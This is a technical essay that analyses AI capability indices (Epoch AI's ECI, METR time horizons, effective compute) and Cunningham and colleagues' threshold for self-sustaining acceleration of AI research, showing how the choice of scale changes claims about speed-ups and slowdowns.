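Claude Fable 5 came out 306 days after GPT-5 and scored 162.5 on the ECI in September 2026, before Epoch AI changed its statistical method. The conversions above give it 3.17 on the 2025 index, a horizon of about 21 hours, and 23 times the effective compute of GPT-5.

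| Yearly rate | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 | GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI points | 17.7 | 14.9 | −16% |
| Doublings of the horizon | 4.0 | 3.3 | −16% |
| Growth of effective compute, in logs | 4.4 | 3.7 | −16% |
| Percentage growth of the ECI | 12.7% | 9.5% | −25% |
| Percentage growth of the 2025 index | 34% | 22% | −36% |
| Expected score on ARC-AGI, in percentage points | 61 | 30 | −51% |
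| New records on the ECI | 5.3 | 8.4 | +57% |
| Minutes of horizon | 153 | 1,279 | 8 times as fast |

The first three rows have to agree because the horizon and the effective compute are conversions of the index, not separate measurements.

Actual measurements on the different scales agree less well than the converted values do. Epoch AI found that progress sped up by 90% on the ECI in April 2024, but by 40% on METR's time horizon in October 2024. If the logarithm of the horizon were an exact linear function of the ECI, both series would show the same acceleration at the same date. The conversion is only approximate, the estimated breaks are noisy, or probably both.

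Percentage growth slows more than the yearly steps because the second step starts from a higher level. Moving the zero changes the size of this slowdown, which would be 41% if the anchors were at 30 and 50. It can't turn the slowdown into an acceleration as long as all the scores stay positive.

ARC-AGI, the set of abstract puzzles, shows the effect of a ceiling. Its published difficulty and slope imply scores of about 4%, 72% and 97% for the three models, so progress appears to slow as scores approach 100%. Progress would appear to speed up on a harder, hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 165 and a slope of 0.1. The expected scores would be 3%, 18% and 44%, and the yearly gain would more than double.

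Counting new records requires only a ranking of the models, but the count depends on how often developers release them. A developer that split one large improvement into ten releases would create ten records instead of one. To check whether release frequency affected its results, Epoch AI also fitted trends to daily values interpolated between releases.

The speed-up is largest when measured in minutes, but even steady exponential growth adds more minutes each year than the year before. The 21-hour figure for Fable 5 is also an extrapolation beyond 16 hours, the limit above which METR considers its measurements unreliable.

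Even the 16% slowdown is weak evidence of a real change. The 90% interval for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which puts the gain since GPT-5 between 11 and 19 points a year. The first period also includes the arrival of reasoning models, which produced a one-time jump of about 4.7 points on Epoch AI's two trend lines. Without that jump, the trend lines rise by 12.6 points a year in the first period and 14.2 in the second, a slight acceleration.

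### A calculation that survives a change of scale

Cunningham and colleagues show how to use an arbitrary scale carefully. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration, with no growth in outside inputs, is

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\cdot \varepsilon_{R,C}\cdot \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

- $g_A/g_R$ is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. When growth is steady, it gives the percentage by which 1% more effort eventually raises efficiency.
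- $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1%. Effort includes human researchers, AI researchers and the compute for experiments.
- $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is the percentage by which capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%.

The condition depends on how much further improvement a 1% improvement in efficiency produces through the feedback loop. The first improvement raises capability, more capable models add to research effort, and the extra effort improves efficiency again. If this second improvement is more than 1%, each round is larger than the last.

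With capability defined as $C = e^{\text{ECI}}$, $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is the proportional increase in research effort for each ECI point, and $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is their slope of 6.5. Efficiency and research effort are both assumed to triple every year, so the first factor is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. The condition becomes

$$\varepsilon_{R,C} > \frac{1}{6.5} \approx 0.15$$

Each ECI point therefore has to add about 15% to research effort.

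The time horizon illustrates why the product $\varepsilon_{R,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}$ doesn't depend on the definition of capability. One ECI point adds about 0.155 to the logarithm of the predicted horizon, so with the horizon as the measure of capability, $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is 6.5 × 0.155 ≈ 1.0. The threshold for $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is then also about 1, so research effort has to grow at least in proportion to the horizon. This is the same condition as research effort growing by at least 15% per ECI point.

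Their estimate of the actual effect starts from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude. Earlier studies, from around the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, had found no clear gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the gain per point is

$$\frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.09$$

Reaching the threshold over those 16 points would have required a gain of nearly 12-fold, about as much as the predicted horizon grew.

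Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, which would be 2% to 4% per point. People's work is also only one input to research, so making people faster raises total research effort by less than the speedup.

However, the engineers were describing Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview was about as capable as Claude Fable 5, the gain is spread over 21 points, or 7% per point. A smaller problem is that the paper uses the step from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 as its example of a one-point step, but that step is 1.8 points in Epoch AI's September data. Opus 4.8 would therefore have to raise research productivity by about 32%, not 15%, to meet the condition.

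The main weakness is that 9% is an average over a period when the effect was probably rising. If the first 8 points added nothing and the last 8 produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent effect would be 17% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to keep rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

### The threshold and the residual

Rearranging the condition shows which part of the growth accounting matters:

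$$\varepsilon_{R,C} > \frac{g_R}{\varepsilon_{C,A}\,g_A}$$

With $C = e^{\text{ECI}}$, the denominator is the residual in points, meaning the number of ECI points that better algorithms add each year. With the values above, it is 6.5 × ln 3 ≈ 7.1 points, and 1.10 / 7.1 gives the 15%.

The threshold therefore depends less on the uncertain slope than it seems to. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a slope of only 4.0 points but algorithmic progress of 6x a year. The product of 4.0 and ln 6 is also about 7.1 points, so the threshold is again 15%. The lower slope and the faster algorithmic progress offset each other because both estimates have to account for the same rise in the index.

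An analyst who takes the two numbers from different studies loses this consistency. A slope of 6.5 and Anson Ho's guess of 10x a year together give the threshold of 7%, but they also imply that algorithms add 15 points a year, more than the whole frontier's gain of about 14 points a year. If research effort still triples every year, an effect of 9% per point would be enough only if algorithms provided about 90% of the frontier's growth.

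That assumption is weak too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than threefold while algorithms improve at the same rate, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

### Why acceleration in capability needs another term

The condition so far is about algorithmic efficiency, which is measured in units of compute and so doesn't depend on how anyone scales capability. Acceleration in capability itself does. If training compute is fixed, capability grows at the rate

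$$g_C = \varepsilon_{C,A}\,g_A$$

Even if $g_A$ is rising, $g_C$ can fall if $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ falls fast enough. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the percentage by which the yearly improvement in efficiency rises when efficiency itself rises by 1%, counting all the feedback. Efficiency accelerates if $\mathcal{E} > 1$, because the improvement then grows faster than the level. For capability, the condition is

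$$\mathcal{E} + \frac{d\ln \varepsilon_{C,A}}{d\ln A} > 1$$

The added term is the superelasticity, the percentage change in $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ when efficiency rises by 1%. The table gives its value on several scales, assuming that the ECI rises by exactly 6.5 points per unit of ln(effective compute).

| What has to accelerate | Superelasticity | Capability accelerates if $\mathcal{E}$ exceeds |
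|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain in ECI points ($C = e^{\text{ECI}}$) | 0 | 1 |
| Percentage growth of the ECI, at 150 | −0.04 | 1.04 |
| Percentage growth of the 2025 index, at 2.65 | −0.10 | 1.10 |
| Percentage growth of the ARC-AGI score, at 72% | −0.99 | 1.99 |
| Yearly gain in minutes of horizon ($C = e^{\text{minutes}}$) | +1.0 | About 0 |

If $\mathcal{E}$ is 0.5, progress in efficiency is slowing down, but the yearly gain in minutes would still increase. If $\mathcal{E}$ is 1.5, efficiency accelerates, but percentage growth in the ARC-AGI score would slow down. Anyone who claims that AI would "accelerate" after automating its own research therefore has to specify what would accelerate.

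Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of a superelasticity near zero depends on the ECI's logistic curves. A different curve could change the superelasticity even if the models stayed the same.

The term can also represent something real. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps to improve algorithms, from broad capability, which raises economic output. Better algorithms might keep improving AI's ability to optimise code while a lack of data holds back other skills. Each improvement in efficiency would then add less to broad capability than the last. A single index can hide this gap between narrow and broad capability. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work, according to its *Our latest work*. None met its standard for employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led the ECI.

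### The candidates compared

The table lists the strongest growth statement that each index permits if its assumptions hold.

| Output index | Type of scale | Permitted growth statement | Meaning of the residual | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Ratio, but growth in reducible loss requires a known floor | "Reducible loss fell 20% this year" | Extra fall in loss at equal compute | The floor is uncertain, and the loss misses post-training |
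| Benchmark accuracy | Ratio for the share of right answers, ordinal for ability | "The model answers 20% more questions correctly" | Extra right answers at equal compute | Scores stop showing progress near the floor and the ceiling |
| Log-odds of accuracy | Interval, if the logistic curve is right | "The log-odds rose by 1 in each of two years" | Extra log-odds at equal compute | Small errors near 0% or 100% become large ones |
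| Latent index (ECI) | Interval, if all benchmarks follow the same kind of curve | "The frontier gained 14 points a year" | Extra index points at equal compute | The assumed curve and the mix of benchmarks can create a change of pace |
| Elo rating | Interval for ratings, ratio for the strengths behind them | "The odds of winning doubled" | Extra rating points against the same opponents at equal compute | It measures wins, and most work has no opponent |
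| Time horizon | Ratio in minutes, approximately interval in logarithms for capability | "The horizon doubles every four months" | Extra growth of the horizon at equal compute | It depends on the tasks, and human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty |
| Compute-equivalent units | Ratio | "The same capability needs a third of the compute each year" | Compute saved by better methods | The saving depends on the reference level, the old method and often an uncertain slope |
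| Price at fixed performance | Ratio | "The price of this level fell tenfold in a year" | Fall in price that cheaper computing doesn't explain, including changes in profit margins | It depends on the level chosen and misses the value of new abilities |
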